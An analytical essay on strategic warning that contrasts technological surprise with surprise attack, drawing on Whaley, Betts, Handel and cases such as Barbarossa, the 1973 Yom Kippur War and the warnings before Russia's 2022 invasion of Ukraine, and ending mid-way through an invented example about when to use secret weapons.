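# Technological Surprise and Surprise Attack as Two Problems of Strategic Warning

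## Two kinds of surprise and the vocabulary of warning

Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is forming, early enough for a government to change its plans, forces or policy. Governments want it about two rather different things: what a rival will soon be able to build, and whether it is about to attack. A technological surprise is harm or disadvantage from a technical capability that the victim did not know of, misjudged, or had no answer to. A surprise attack is one whose occurrence, time, place or method the victim did not expect or was not ready for.

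In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than American intelligence had expected. American analysts knew about the Soviet bomb project but misjudged how soon it could produce a weapon. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet leaders already knew how powerful the German army was. They were wrong about whether and when Hitler would attack.

### The terms

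Most of the vocabulary comes from people who watch for attacks. Cynthia Grabo, who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacker's forces are already moving or cannot be recalled. A radar operator who sees bombers crossing the coast can give tactical warning. It lets a commander man the guns, but it leaves almost no time to move an army or hold a cabinet meeting.

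Strategic warning leaves time for larger measures, military or diplomatic, and at best the threatened country prevents the attack. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of deception and surprise in war, quotes the Associated Press's Berlin bureau chief, who heard in late May 1941 that German troops would march into Russia on 22 June. The report gave about four weeks of strategic warning to any government that received and believed it. Grabo holds that a warning is useless while it stays in an analyst's head, and that the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned".

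Capability is what an actor is able to do with the technology, industry and forces it has. Intention is what the actor has decided to do, and it can change without visible signs. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union plainly had the divisions to occupy Czechoslovakia, but it was unclear whether its leaders would send them until they did so in August. Grabo argues that intentions are hard to read partly because nobody can count political decisions the way one counts tanks, and partly because a state needs to take few political steps before it attacks. But capability can also be evidence of intention. When a country suddenly masses far more troops than it could need for its own defence, she treats the buildup as strong evidence that its leaders expect to use them.

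A capability estimate is a judgement of what an adversary can build, by what date, and how well it will work. The American forecast of the Soviet bomb was one such estimate, and it was wrong about the date.

An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if the feared development is under way. American intelligence officers began to list such events in the late 1940s, alarmed by the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other crises. Typical indicators of an attack are units leaving their home bases for forward positions and the army requisitioning civilian transport. How informative an event is depends on its probability if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if no attack is coming. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chance of an attack at one in twenty, then learns that the army has requisitioned trucks, which she thinks is four times as likely before an attack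 as in an ordinary season. The odds of an attack rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, or a chance of about one in six. She should be much more worried, though peace is still more likely. If armies requisitioned trucks just as often for exercises, the ratio would be one and the news would not change her estimate.

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it warned of. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, and each time a warning that had been correct when issued became a false alarm. Grabo writes that neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces when the attack came on 10 May 1940.

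Whaley tried to measure this "cry wolf" effect on 163 military operations from 1914 onwards. False alarms preceded 20 of them, and surprise followed in 17 of those (85%), compared with 85 of the 143 operations without a false alarm (59%). He called the data crude, and his collection also has too few operations that involved neither surprise nor attempted deception, so the gap is only suggestive. The more useful detail may be that in at least five of the 17 cases the sources had been right but the enemy had postponed the attack, so good informants lost credibility just before they delivered their final warning.

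### Where Whaley and Kam put technology

Whaley observed that military writers usually treat surprise as all or nothing. He divided it into five modes: intention, time, place, strength and style. Intention is whether there will be an attack at all, and he regarded it as in one sense a precondition of the rest. Strength is how much force the attacker commits. Style is the form the operation takes, which covers the details of the plan, the tactics and the types of weapon.

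Ephraim Kam's book *Surprise Attack* (Betts also wrote a book with this main title) divides the causes of surprise into four factors. Finkel's chapter *Prediction and Intelligence*, on how armies plan their forces, gives them as the attack itself, its timing, its place, and the attacker's method and means of applying force. The two lists are nearly the same.

| What the victim misjudges | Whaley's mode | Share of his 108 cases of surprise | Kam's factor |
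|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack will come | Intention | 33% | The attack itself |
| When | Time | 66% | Timing |
| Where | Place | 72% | Place |
| With how much force | Strength | 57% | No separate factor |
| By what plan, tactics or weapons | Style | 26% | Method |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one operation can surprise its victim in several ways at once. Only 16 of the 108 involved a single mode. Combining modes also seems to have helped the side that launched the operation, which met with outright defeat in 35 of the 59 cases without surprise but in only one of the 50 cases where it achieved surprise in three or more modes.

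Both writers put technology in the bottom row. Whaley knew that other authors nearly always gave new weapons a special category, but he classed them under style anyway. Kam put technological innovation under method, along with doctrinal innovation. (Doctrinal surprise comes from a new way of using weapons that the victim already knew.) This placement makes sense for someone who studies battles. Defenders encountered poison gas at Ypres in 1915 and massed tanks at Cambrai in 1917 as part of an attack. They had misjudged how the enemy would attack, including the weapons it would use.

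The arrangement obscures the role of technology even on the battlefield, though. Style combines new weapons with odd tactics and unexpected plans, so the 28 cases under that heading don't show how often technology caused the surprise. Whaley also measured the intensity of a surprise by counting its modes, so the atomic bomb at Hiroshima gets one point for style, as would an unusual infantry tactic. He granted that grading the depth of surprise within each mode would be more realistic, but he used the simple count because data for it were much easier to find.

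### Surprise without an attack

The larger problem is that some technological surprises involve no attack. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 had a date and a location, but these were not the time and place of an attack. "Style" does not fit well either, because there was no military operation. American planners still had to give up the assumption that they alone had the bomb, sooner than they had planned.

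Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) collect several cases like this in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. The 1949 test helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957 because a country they thought backward had launched a satellite first, and Washington created the Advanced Research Projects Agency the next year. India's nuclear tests of 1998 changed the balance of power in its region. More recently, the Chinese AI system DeepSeek upset US policymakers' assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. None of these events was an attack, but each called for a response on the scale that governments otherwise reserve for attacks.

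Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprise by its effects, as a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and they add that a technology can be so disruptive that its impact matters more than the actors involved. The definition is very broad, covering even the printing press and asbestos, and is broader than one would want for a study of rival states. But it includes peacetime cases that a list of the features of an attack would miss.

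Technological surprise puts a country at a disadvantage that grows over time. According to the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, the technology behind a surprise challenges existing strategy and tactics "either in peace or in war". The surprised country is then under pressure to rush its own competing technology or its countermeasures (tactics and devices that cancel a new weapon's advantage), and rushed programmes are more likely to contain mistakes. The country may have years before anyone uses the weapon against it, but may need even longer to develop an answer.

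Specialists in warning have not always treated technological surprise as part of their work. Grabo lists many things American leaders wanted to know about in advance, including invasions, revolutions, the 1973 oil crisis, cheating on arms control agreements, drug trafficking and terrorism, but she does not list a rival's new weapon as a separate problem. She says that by warning she mainly means warning of possible military action by a foreign power.

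### Handel, Betts and the question between them

Michael Handel, who wrote the main study of technological surprise, taught at the US Naval War College and was a founding editor of the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz 2024) attributes the energy of his work on intelligence to October 1973, when Egypt and Syria caught Israel unprepared on Yom Kippur. Handel published a monograph on that failure in 1976 and an article on "the inevitability of surprise" in 1977. His article "Technological Surprise in War", about fifty pages long, appeared in *Intelligence and National Security* in 1987. He died in 2001, and readers today probably know him better for his comparisons of Clausewitz and Sun Tzu.

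Richard Betts is a political scientist at Columbia University who worked in the 1970s for the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the American intelligence agencies. His publication list at Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies includes three works on surprise published between 1978 and 1982: "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures are Inevitable" (1978), "Surprise Despite Warning: Why Sudden Attacks Succeed" (winter 1980–81), and the book *Surprise Attack: Lessons for Defense Planning* (1982). As the titles suggest, a good part of his argument is that attackers often succeed against victims who had been warned. In 2003 he and Thomas Mahnken edited a volume of essays in Handel's honour.

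Handel wrote about surprise attack and technological surprise in separate works a decade apart, which suggests he thought them different enough to need separate treatment. It does not show that states are surprised for different reasons in the two cases, which is the question to be tested.

In *Prediction and Intelligence*, Finkel argues that technological and doctrinal surprise depends less than any other type on reading the enemy's intentions. Even surprise in strength, which sounds like a matter of capability, depends more on intentions. His example is the German concentration of forces in the Ardennes in December 1944, when the Allies had to work out what the Germans meant to do with those forces. If avoiding technological surprise requires a different judgement from avoiding surprise attack, based on different evidence, we would expect people to get it wrong in different ways.

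Actual cases can combine both kinds of surprise. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the invasion plan for at least a year. Wirtz, who warns that the full record is still years away, reports that officials dismissed the plan because they thought Hamas could not carry it out. Days before the attack, analysts judged that Hamas could break through the border barrier at a few spots at most, but it broke through at about thirty. This was a surprise attack, yet a large part of the error concerned capability. Conversely, Langan Riekhof and Lin list the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 under new capabilities, but by their own account Americans already knew that such missiles existed and were surprised that Moscow dared to send them so close.

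If the same mistakes cause both kinds of failure, such as mirror-imaging (assuming that an adversary reasons or designs as one would oneself), then a government that trains its analysts to avoid them will get better at warning of both. If the causes differ, a state could become very good at detecting an army on the move and remain just as likely to misjudge what its rival's laboratories will produce.

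## How warning of an attack works and why it fails

A warning of attack is useful only if five steps succeed in order. Someone must collect the indicators, analysts must work out what they mean, the warning must reach the country's leaders, the leaders must decide to act, and the forces must get ready before the enemy arrives. If each step succeeded nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about six times out of ten.

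In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts judged that the leaders who read intelligence analysis make the crucial mistakes most often, that analysts make them occasionally, and that the collectors of raw information seldom do. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), his study of mid-twentieth-century cases, he blamed political leaders' disbelief more than any failure by intelligence services to warn them.

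### From indicators to ready forces

Intelligence agencies rarely miss the preparations for a land invasion, because the attacker has to bring troops, fuel and ammunition up to the border. Azar Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), holds that defenders could see this buildup in almost every land invasion of the twentieth century. Attacks from the sea or the air are easier to hide. But agencies also collect a great deal of irrelevant information, which is hard to tell from useful evidence until the attack has happened. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 book on Pearl Harbor shaped the modern study of surprise, called the useful evidence signals and the rest noise.

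Attackers add to the noise on purpose. A double agent can feed the enemy false reports, but each use risks exposing him. In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) modeled when to use such an asset and when to save it for something more important. A clever enemy will therefore behave honestly in small matters and deceive in the largest one, so a source's good record is least reassuring when the stakes are highest.

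Analysts then have to explain what the collectors have seen, and troops may be on a border for several reasons besides war. In 1968 the Soviet Union presented its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia as a Warsaw Pact exercise. After 1971, Israelis took Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's threats of war as partly a show for the Egyptian public. Iraq massed its army near Kuwait in 1990 in full view of American satellites, but American, Kuwaiti and Israeli officials concluded that Saddam Hussein was posturing to win a disputed oil field.

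That mistake was reasonable, because a bluff works only if it looks like preparation for a real attack. A government that is bluffing will therefore move nearly the same tanks to nearly the same places as one that means to attack, and more photographs of the tanks won't help an analyst distinguish the two. Betts lists this ambiguity of evidence first among the reasons analysts can't be certain.

An accurate warning may stall in the bureaucracy or with a superior who won't pass it on, so *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) scores communication separately from analysis. Leaders are also short of time. Betts recalls that when he was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

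Leaders who read the raw reports themselves can still misjudge a crisis. A Senate committee found that before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers followed the latest raw data and neglected the more careful analyses. Before the Middle East war of October 1973, officials made the opposite error, dismissing warning indicators because finished analyses had played down the chance of war. A rule that prevented one of these failures would have encouraged the other. Betts has such cases in mind when he calls many sources of error dilemmas that no reorganisation will cure.

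Betts places most of the blame on the leaders' decision. A warning of war usually means that their policy has failed. If they believe it, they have to spend a lot of money, take people away from their jobs and perhaps alarm an enemy who might otherwise not have attacked. So they ask for better evidence. The evidence often improves if they wait, but each day of waiting leaves the army less time to prepare.

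Responding to a warning can take a long time, especially for a country that relies on reservists. If its leaders take three days to decide and the reserves take two days to reach the front, a warning four days ahead comes one day too late. Betts, like Whaley, wanted people to treat surprise as a matter of degree, and one good reason to do so is that a half-mobilised army is much better off than one that hasn't begun to mobilise.

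Betts's main finding is that the victims of surprise attacks usually had warning but failed to act on it in time. His cases include Western Europe in 1940, the Soviet Union in 1941, Korea and three Arab-Israeli wars. This criticism of the victims is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because historians know which reports came true. The leaders at the time also had reports that pointed towards peace, and may have seen similar alarming reports in years when nobody attacked. They could have had plenty of evidence that an attack was coming and still been unsure.

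### Postponed attacks and false alarms

The date of an attack is hard to predict even in principle. An attacker can decide late, and no spy can report a decision before it is made. The attacker can also cancel or postpone the attack, which discredits correct warnings, as Hitler's delays did before May 1940.

A good warning can even make itself false. If analysts predict an attack and the government mobilises, the enemy may give up because he has lost the advantage of surprise. Betts takes this point from the historian Avi Shlaim, and also tells the story of a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers told him that war was coming, and every year he denied it and, by his own account, was wrong only twice.

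An invented example shows how he could be right so often and still be of little use. Suppose the chance of an attack in any week is 0.2%, or roughly one attack every ten years. The warning system sounds an alarm in 90% of the weeks when an attack is coming and in 5% of the weeks when none is. Over 10,000 weeks, the results would look like this.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 18 | 2 | 20 |
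| No attack coming | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 alarms precede an attack, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 3.5%. Bayes' rule gives this figure as 0.002 × 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.002 × 0.9 and 0.998 × 0.05. The system is still useful, because an attack is about seventeen times as likely after an alarm as it was before. But the leaders will experience two or three false alarms a year, and about 28 for every true one. The Foreign Office man, who never sounds the alarm, would be right in 99.8% of weeks, compared with only 95% for the warning system.

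Eli Zeira, who led Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later made the same point with a story about two parrots. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace. For thousands of days the blue parrot is right, which gives people reason to believe it.

If detection rose from 90% to 100%, the chance of an attack after an alarm would rise only to 3.9%. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5% instead, the chance would rise to about 26%. The easy way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before sounding an alarm, but then the system misses more real attacks. At the original rates, a second alarm from an independent source of the same quality would raise the chance to about 39%. But two sources aren't independent if the same double agent feeds both, or if the same analyst interprets both with the same assumption in mind.

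Leaders still shouldn't ignore an alarm. At a 3.5% chance of attack, it makes sense to mobilise whenever that would cost less than 3.5% of the damage it would prevent if the attack came. A country that could lose the war in its first days might rationally mobilise at every alarm, but it's hard to imagine a cabinet still doing so after ten false ones.

### The German attack of June 1941

In December 1940 Hitler ordered his generals to be ready to invade the Soviet Union by mid-May 1941. He then sent part of his army into the Balkans and postponed the invasion until 22 June. As a result, when the final reports were coming in, the informants who had reported a May attack seemed to have been wrong.

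By then Stalin had received many warnings. Churchill had sent him one in April, and Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, had sent several. The Germans had assembled some three million men, too many to hide, and Stalin's problem was working out why they were there. According to Gat, he saw the build-up partly as pressure in a quarrel over Eastern Europe, above all over Romania and its oil, and partly as a precaution by Germans who feared a Soviet attack. German deception encouraged the first reading. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Whaley argued that the Germans spread rumours of a coming ultimatum so that Stalin would expect demands before any shooting. On this account, a clear but false story misled him more than an excess of noise did.

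Stalin's subordinates did little to correct him. In March the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, forwarded reports of German war plans but advised treating talk of an attack that spring as disinformation. He had good reason not to contradict Stalin, since several of his predecessors had died in the purges.

Stalin knew that the purges had damaged the Red Army, and he wanted time for it to recover. So he increased deliveries of raw materials to Germany and forbade anything that might look like a provocation, including air and ground patrols across the border. According to Betts, Stalin believed that avoiding such defensive measures could avert the attack. That policy made sense only if Hitler was still undecided. If Hitler had already chosen war, each precaution Stalin gave up made the invasion easier.

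Late on 21 June Stalin finally allowed an alert. The order still warned commanders against provocations, and many units had not received it when the Germans attacked a few hours later. German aircraft destroyed hundreds of Soviet planes on the ground that morning. Soviet collectors had gathered the intelligence, but the warning failed because intelligence chiefs softened it and Stalin rejected it, leaving the army only hours to respond.

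### Israel and October 1973

Israel in 1973 had a small standing army and large reserves, so its defence depended on a warning early enough to call up the reserves. The military intelligence directorate, AMAN, was responsible for giving that warning. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike the interior of Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This assumption was known in Israel as the Concept.

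The Concept rested on good intelligence that Egypt's leaders had wanted long-range aircraft and missiles before going to war. But in late 1972 Sadat dropped that condition and settled on a limited war to cross the Suez Canal and break the diplomatic deadlock. Handel (1977) concluded in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that a state that cares more about political gains than military victory may start a war whatever the balance of forces.

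The first test came in the spring, when reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began to prepare the army under an alert called Blue-White. Zeira thought war was unlikely. No attack came, and the alert was expensive. Betts, citing a 1977 letter or conversation with Handel, reports that Elazar later complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May than it did in October.

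*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, a study based on records of the time, seriously challenges this usual account. It holds that Israel called up reserves that spring for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that Israel's other measures concerned the medium and long term. It also says the Concept had already failed by then, because Libyan Mirage jets and Iraqi Hunters had reached Egypt in April and given it some ability to strike inside Israel. If this is right, the alarm cost less than people usually suppose, though Elazar could still have lost credibility over it. The alarm was also useful, because during Blue-White the army moved the equipment of a reserve armoured brigade closer to the front, and Gat credits that move with helping to save the Golan Heights in October.

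On 13 September Israeli pilots shot down twelve Syrian aircraft. When Syria then massed troops opposite the Golan, AMAN concluded that the Syrians feared another Israeli attack. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was still formally at war with Israel, came to a secret meeting near Tel Aviv and warned of war. Egypt was meanwhile massing forces along the canal, and AMAN took this for another of the exercises the Egyptians had held for years.

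On 5 October AMAN circulated a long list of signs that the Egyptian and Syrian armies had finished preparing to attack. Five of its six senior analysts of the two countries now thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who relied on AMAN knew only its official view. That night Ashraf Marwan, a confidant of Sadat who spied for Israel, warned that the war was about to begin.

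Israel did respond to this warning, but very late, beginning to mobilise on the morning of 6 October, the holy day of Yom Kippur. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, writes that the army was too late in proposing to call up the reserves, that leaders feared a full call-up would lead to escalation, and that they decided not to strike first. Commanders near the canal held their tanks back from forward positions in case the Egyptians mistook the movement for an attack. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, and their anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles were a further surprise.

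Israel fared somewhat better on the Golan. In early October, although AMAN thought war unlikely, the army responded to the size of the Syrian force by sending another armoured brigade, which raised the number of Israeli tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat argues that the Golan would have fallen without the extra tanks and the last-minute call-up. Preparing for what the Syrians could do therefore limited the damage from AMAN's misjudgment of their intentions.

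The government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. After hearing 58 witnesses, it criticised the Concept and, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, recommended the dismissal of four intelligence officers, including Zeira. A writer in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune denies that the Concept explains the initial failure and says the commission was looking for respectable grounds for blaming intelligence. This case fits Betts's account less well than 1941 does, because Israel's leaders did not hear how worried the analysts were, whereas Stalin received warnings and dismissed them. Betts could reply, probably rightly, that Israel's leaders had shared the Concept for years and had little wish to hear evidence against it.

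### Handel's risk paradox

In both cases the victim had a sensible reason to doubt that an attack would come. Hitler would have to fight the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated, and Egypt would have to fight an enemy with a much stronger air force. Handel generalized that the greater the risk of an operation, "the less likely it seems, and the less risky it becomes".

Suppose a bold plan would succeed one time in ten against an alert defender and eight times in ten against an unready one. A defender who considers only the first number will dismiss the plan as hopeless and take no precautions, which raises the attacker's chance of success to eight in ten. The paradox applies only to plans that could succeed with surprise, because a plan that would fail even against an unready defender gains nothing from looking absurd.

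Handel did not spell out why victims behave this way, but Wirtz tries to in *Theory of Surprise*. Weak states are drawn to surprise because it offers them things they could never win in an open fight. Strong states have less need of it, and they judge an enemy's plan by how it would fare against their own forces at full readiness, which reassures them that the attack would fail. A weak state can also easily hide its preparations from people who aren't looking for them, or persuade a strong state that it won't do anything suicidal.

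The victim is often right that the enemy's plan is a mistake. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that North Vietnam would try to start an uprising in the South, because they rightly believed that the southerners would not revolt. In September 1962 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba because doing so would be too dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev's own advisers had repeatedly warned him that the American reaction would wipe out any gains, but he sent the missiles anyway. An analyst warning of such an attack therefore has to persuade superiors that the enemy is about to make a serious mistake, and they naturally reply that the enemy must know better.

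Handel sometimes wrote as though only the weaker side had any incentive to use surprise. Wirtz thinks it safer to say only that the weaker side is more likely to risk everything on it. A very strong attacker can also take a reckless gamble, as Germany did in 1941.

### Whether such failures are inevitable

Betts argued in 1978 that reorganisation can't prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and institutions gradually let their reforms decay. Many popular remedies also cause new errors while they correct old ones. Handel had reached a similar view in 1977. He found no direct link between how much information a country has and how well it avoids surprise, and concluded that armies should plan to fight with no warning at all.

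Gat offers the starkest evidence for this side. He lists thirteen wars of the twentieth century that began with an attempt at surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and says the list is complete. All thirteen attacks achieved surprise. Whaley's larger collection contains 59 operations without surprise, but it includes operations in the middle of wars, when soldiers are already on guard. Gat argues that if surprise works every time at the start of a war, the biases or procedures of one victim can't explain it.

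Gat's list of successful surprise attacks may show less about warning than he thinks. An attacker who finds the enemy alert can wait, so the attacks that go ahead are mostly those for which the victim was unready. Gat accepts that attackers can wait and still finds an unbroken run of successes astonishing. But a warning that led an attacker to give up would not appear on his list. The list shows that attackers choose their moment well, but not how often an alert defender has deterred them.

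Ariel Levite disagreed with the pessimists in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had uncovered the Japanese plan and the US Navy was waiting. He argued that the Americans had little specific warning of Pearl Harbor but excellent warning of Midway, which they used. Leaders who doubt vague evidence may well believe precise evidence, so collecting more and better intelligence should help.

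Betts responded in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). The comparison's obvious weakness is that the United States was already at war by the time of Midway. Nobody had to persuade Admiral Nimitz that Japan might attack, and sending out his carriers carried no risk of provoking a war. The leaders in Betts's cases faced a much harder decision. Marwan's 1973 warning is a better test because it came in peacetime, and it gives Levite some support. Israel mobilised within hours of hearing from a trusted and specific source, after weeks of evidence about troop movements had failed to persuade it to do so. But the warning came too late for the reserves to reach the front in time.

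Avner Barnea (2025), a more recent reformist writing in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, replied to Gat that intelligence has had successes too. He writes that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would fall, and that Israel stockpiled oil as a result. He also complains that Israel has never properly tried reform. The Agranat Commission recommended an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister, but the one man who took the job resigned after a year because he lacked resources and cooperation.

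Barnea recommends that Israel learn from the United States and Britain, which reform their agencies continually. A footnote in *Analysis, War, and Decision* makes this look less promising. After the 1973 war, Shlaim collected proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence, such as a central evaluation unit and more autonomy for civilian agencies. Betts found that the United States already had, or had tried, an equivalent of each, but American intelligence had also failed to predict the war.

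The two sides disagree less than the word "inevitable" suggests. Betts is surely right that some attacks will always get through, since even the hypothetical system above misses one in ten. Reformers need only show that the share of attacks missed can fall. Nobody has shown that reorganisation lowers it, and the American experience in 1973 counts against the idea. There is better evidence that a source close to the enemy's leaders can help, but no government can be sure of having one when it needs it. Gat denies that he considers surprise nearly inevitable. He wants countries to keep enough force in place to avoid a catastrophe if no warning comes.

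### The American warnings before February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a good test of these arguments because the United States warned of it publicly, months ahead. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) recounts that from early December 2021 American officials gave the press intelligence about the Russian build-up, including satellite photographs. They said that Russia had plans for an invasion with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022, although by their count only about 70,000 were then in place. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade and that an attack was likely within days.

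American intelligence got the intention right and the timing nearly right. Gat, who treats the case as an exception to his rule, says the Americans announced the date the Russians had actually set, and the Russians then postponed the attack by two days. He suspects a source high in the Russian leadership, because he thinks nobody could have worked out so exact a date from troop movements. Washington has not said how it knew. If Gat is right, Levite's argument predicts this kind of success.

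What happened next seems closer to Betts's account. American officials shared their findings widely with allies, yet LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states took the warnings seriously. The French and Germans remembered American claims about Iraq before the 2003 war, and some officials also recalled that Washington had just overestimated how long the Afghan government would last. In February the American secretary of state told Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, by telephone that the invasion was about to happen. Borrell later said that "we did not believe" it. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave in a hurry by car.

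Ukraine's own leaders, according to Gat, thought that Putin was using his army to extract concessions. Many outside experts doubted the invasion for the reason Handel would have expected. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what they wrote, finds that they mostly argued that Putin would not order an invasion because it would do Russia enormous damage. They gave too little weight to his growing willingness to take risks. A group of Ukrainian military experts argued in January that an attempt to take most of the country would be "an adventure with no chance of success". Their military judgement was largely sound, since the first assault failed to take Kyiv, but it was useless for predicting whether Russia would attack.

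The Americans could accept the warning more easily than victims usually can, because acting on it demanded less of them. Biden had already ruled out sending troops to fight Russia, so believing the warning did not commit him to a war or a mobilisation. Germany and France would have had to give up hopes of a diplomatic settlement, and Ukraine's leaders had to worry about panic and a collapsing economy.

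Publishing the intelligence also had risks. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph on American intelligence sharing with Ukraine, describes how the administration had to weigh its aims against the danger of exposing its sources. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* adds the danger that the warnings would look like false alarms, and critics were already mocking them as such. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the alliance hoped to make an invasion less likely by exposing Russian attempts to create a pretext. If it had worked and Russia had not invaded, the Russian foreign minister, who had called the warnings "hysteria", would have seemed right, and Washington would have found it harder to persuade its allies the next time.

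American intelligence read Putin's intentions correctly but greatly overestimated what his army could do. Some officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days and the war to end within weeks.

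## Handel's account of technological surprise and the typologies that followed

Handel's 1987 article *Technological Surprise in War* is about misjudgements of an enemy's capabilities, particularly those of his weapons. The article reappeared in Handel's 1989 book *War, Strategy and Intelligence*.

*Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) summarises Handel's article as a typology of technological surprises, an account of the conditions for them, and a set of ways to enhance or counter them. Kott, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, retells two of Handel's Second World War cases, and the National Academies retell a third. Handel expected such cases to continue, with many more new weapons appearing in each succeeding war.

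The reprint begins with an epigraph about how inventors don't know what the army wants and soldiers don't know how much science could do for them. This mutual ignorance probably makes surprise more likely, because officers who don't know what their own scientists could build will find it hard to imagine what the enemy's scientists are building.

### What the victims in these cases lacked

In 1943 German submarines surprised the Allies with a new acoustic torpedo, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Existing defences couldn't stop it. But the British already had a device that ships could tow behind them, and their engineers quickly improved it so that the torpedoes exploded harmlessly.

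German crews had already used the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun against British tanks near Arras in May 1940. When they did so again in North Africa in 1941, according to Handel, the British collected so little intelligence about the battles that they remained unaware of the weapon for several months after its first use there. The British also had excellent anti-aircraft guns in the desert, but a rigid regimental culture kept them from using these guns against German tanks. This was largely a doctrinal surprise, because the British had the technology but did not expect the way the Germans used it.

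Another of Kott's cases, which he takes from Finkel, is the Soviet T-34 tank. When the Germans invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, they achieved one of the most complete surprise attacks in history, but within weeks the T-34 surprised them in turn, because their own tanks could hardly damage it. The T-34 did not save the Soviet army from terrible defeats that summer, but the case shows that a country can plan a surprise attack very well while knowing rather little about its enemy's weapons.

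These cases also show that a government can know a weapon exists, and even have good photographs of it, and still suffer a technological surprise. It may not know how the enemy will use the weapon, or it may understand the weapon perfectly and have nothing that stops it.

### The life of a secret weapon

A weapon does the enemy no harm while it is being developed, and each month of development gives him another chance to hear about it or invent it himself. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017), a US Air Force intelligence officer, compared how long three technological leads lasted: Britain's in early-warning radar, and America's in atomic weapons and in stealth aircraft, which enemy radar struggles to detect. Brow looked at four conditions that might explain the differences: the political rivalry, each side's scientific and industrial resources, how well the leading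 country kept its secrets, and how well it fitted the new technology into its forces.

The British lead in radar was short, as was the American atomic lead, which lasted only four years from Hiroshima to the Soviet test. The American lead in stealth was long. Three cases are too few to show which of four conditions matters most. Brow usefully points out that a lead over a weak country should last longer than a lead over a rival with similar scientists and factories. The United States designed stealth aircraft to fight the Soviet Union but used them mainly against weaker countries, starting with Iraq in 1991, so their long success is weaker evidence of how they would perform against an equal.

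Once the first units of a new weapon are built, commanders have to decide whether to use them at once or wait until they have enough to use in mass. The British used the tank early. They had 49 ready for the Somme in September 1916, of which only 32 reached the starting line, and the Germans learned that such machines existed before there were enough of them to win a battle. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British used more than 400 and broke through the German trenches on the first day.

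Keeping the tank secret until Cambrai might not have served the British better. Crews and commanders learned a great deal from the failures of 1916 about breakdowns and about which ground a tank could cross, and they probably couldn't have learned all of it on a training field. An army that waits for mass production before using a new weapon may end up with several hundred machines that its soldiers don't know how to use.

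Germany's first large gas attack on the Western Front, at Ypres in April 1915, was another early use. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the Germans had not brought up enough reserves to exploit it. Allied soldiers improvised masks within days.

The choice resembles the one in Axelrod's model of the double agent, whom a spymaster can use now or save for something bigger. As an invented example, suppose a factory makes ten of a new weapon a month, and the enemy will need six months from first use to find a countermeasure. The secret lasts 20 months on average but could get out at any time, and the weapons are worthless if it gets out before they are used. The benefit can be counted in weapon-months, meaning one weapon in use for one month before the countermeasure arrives.

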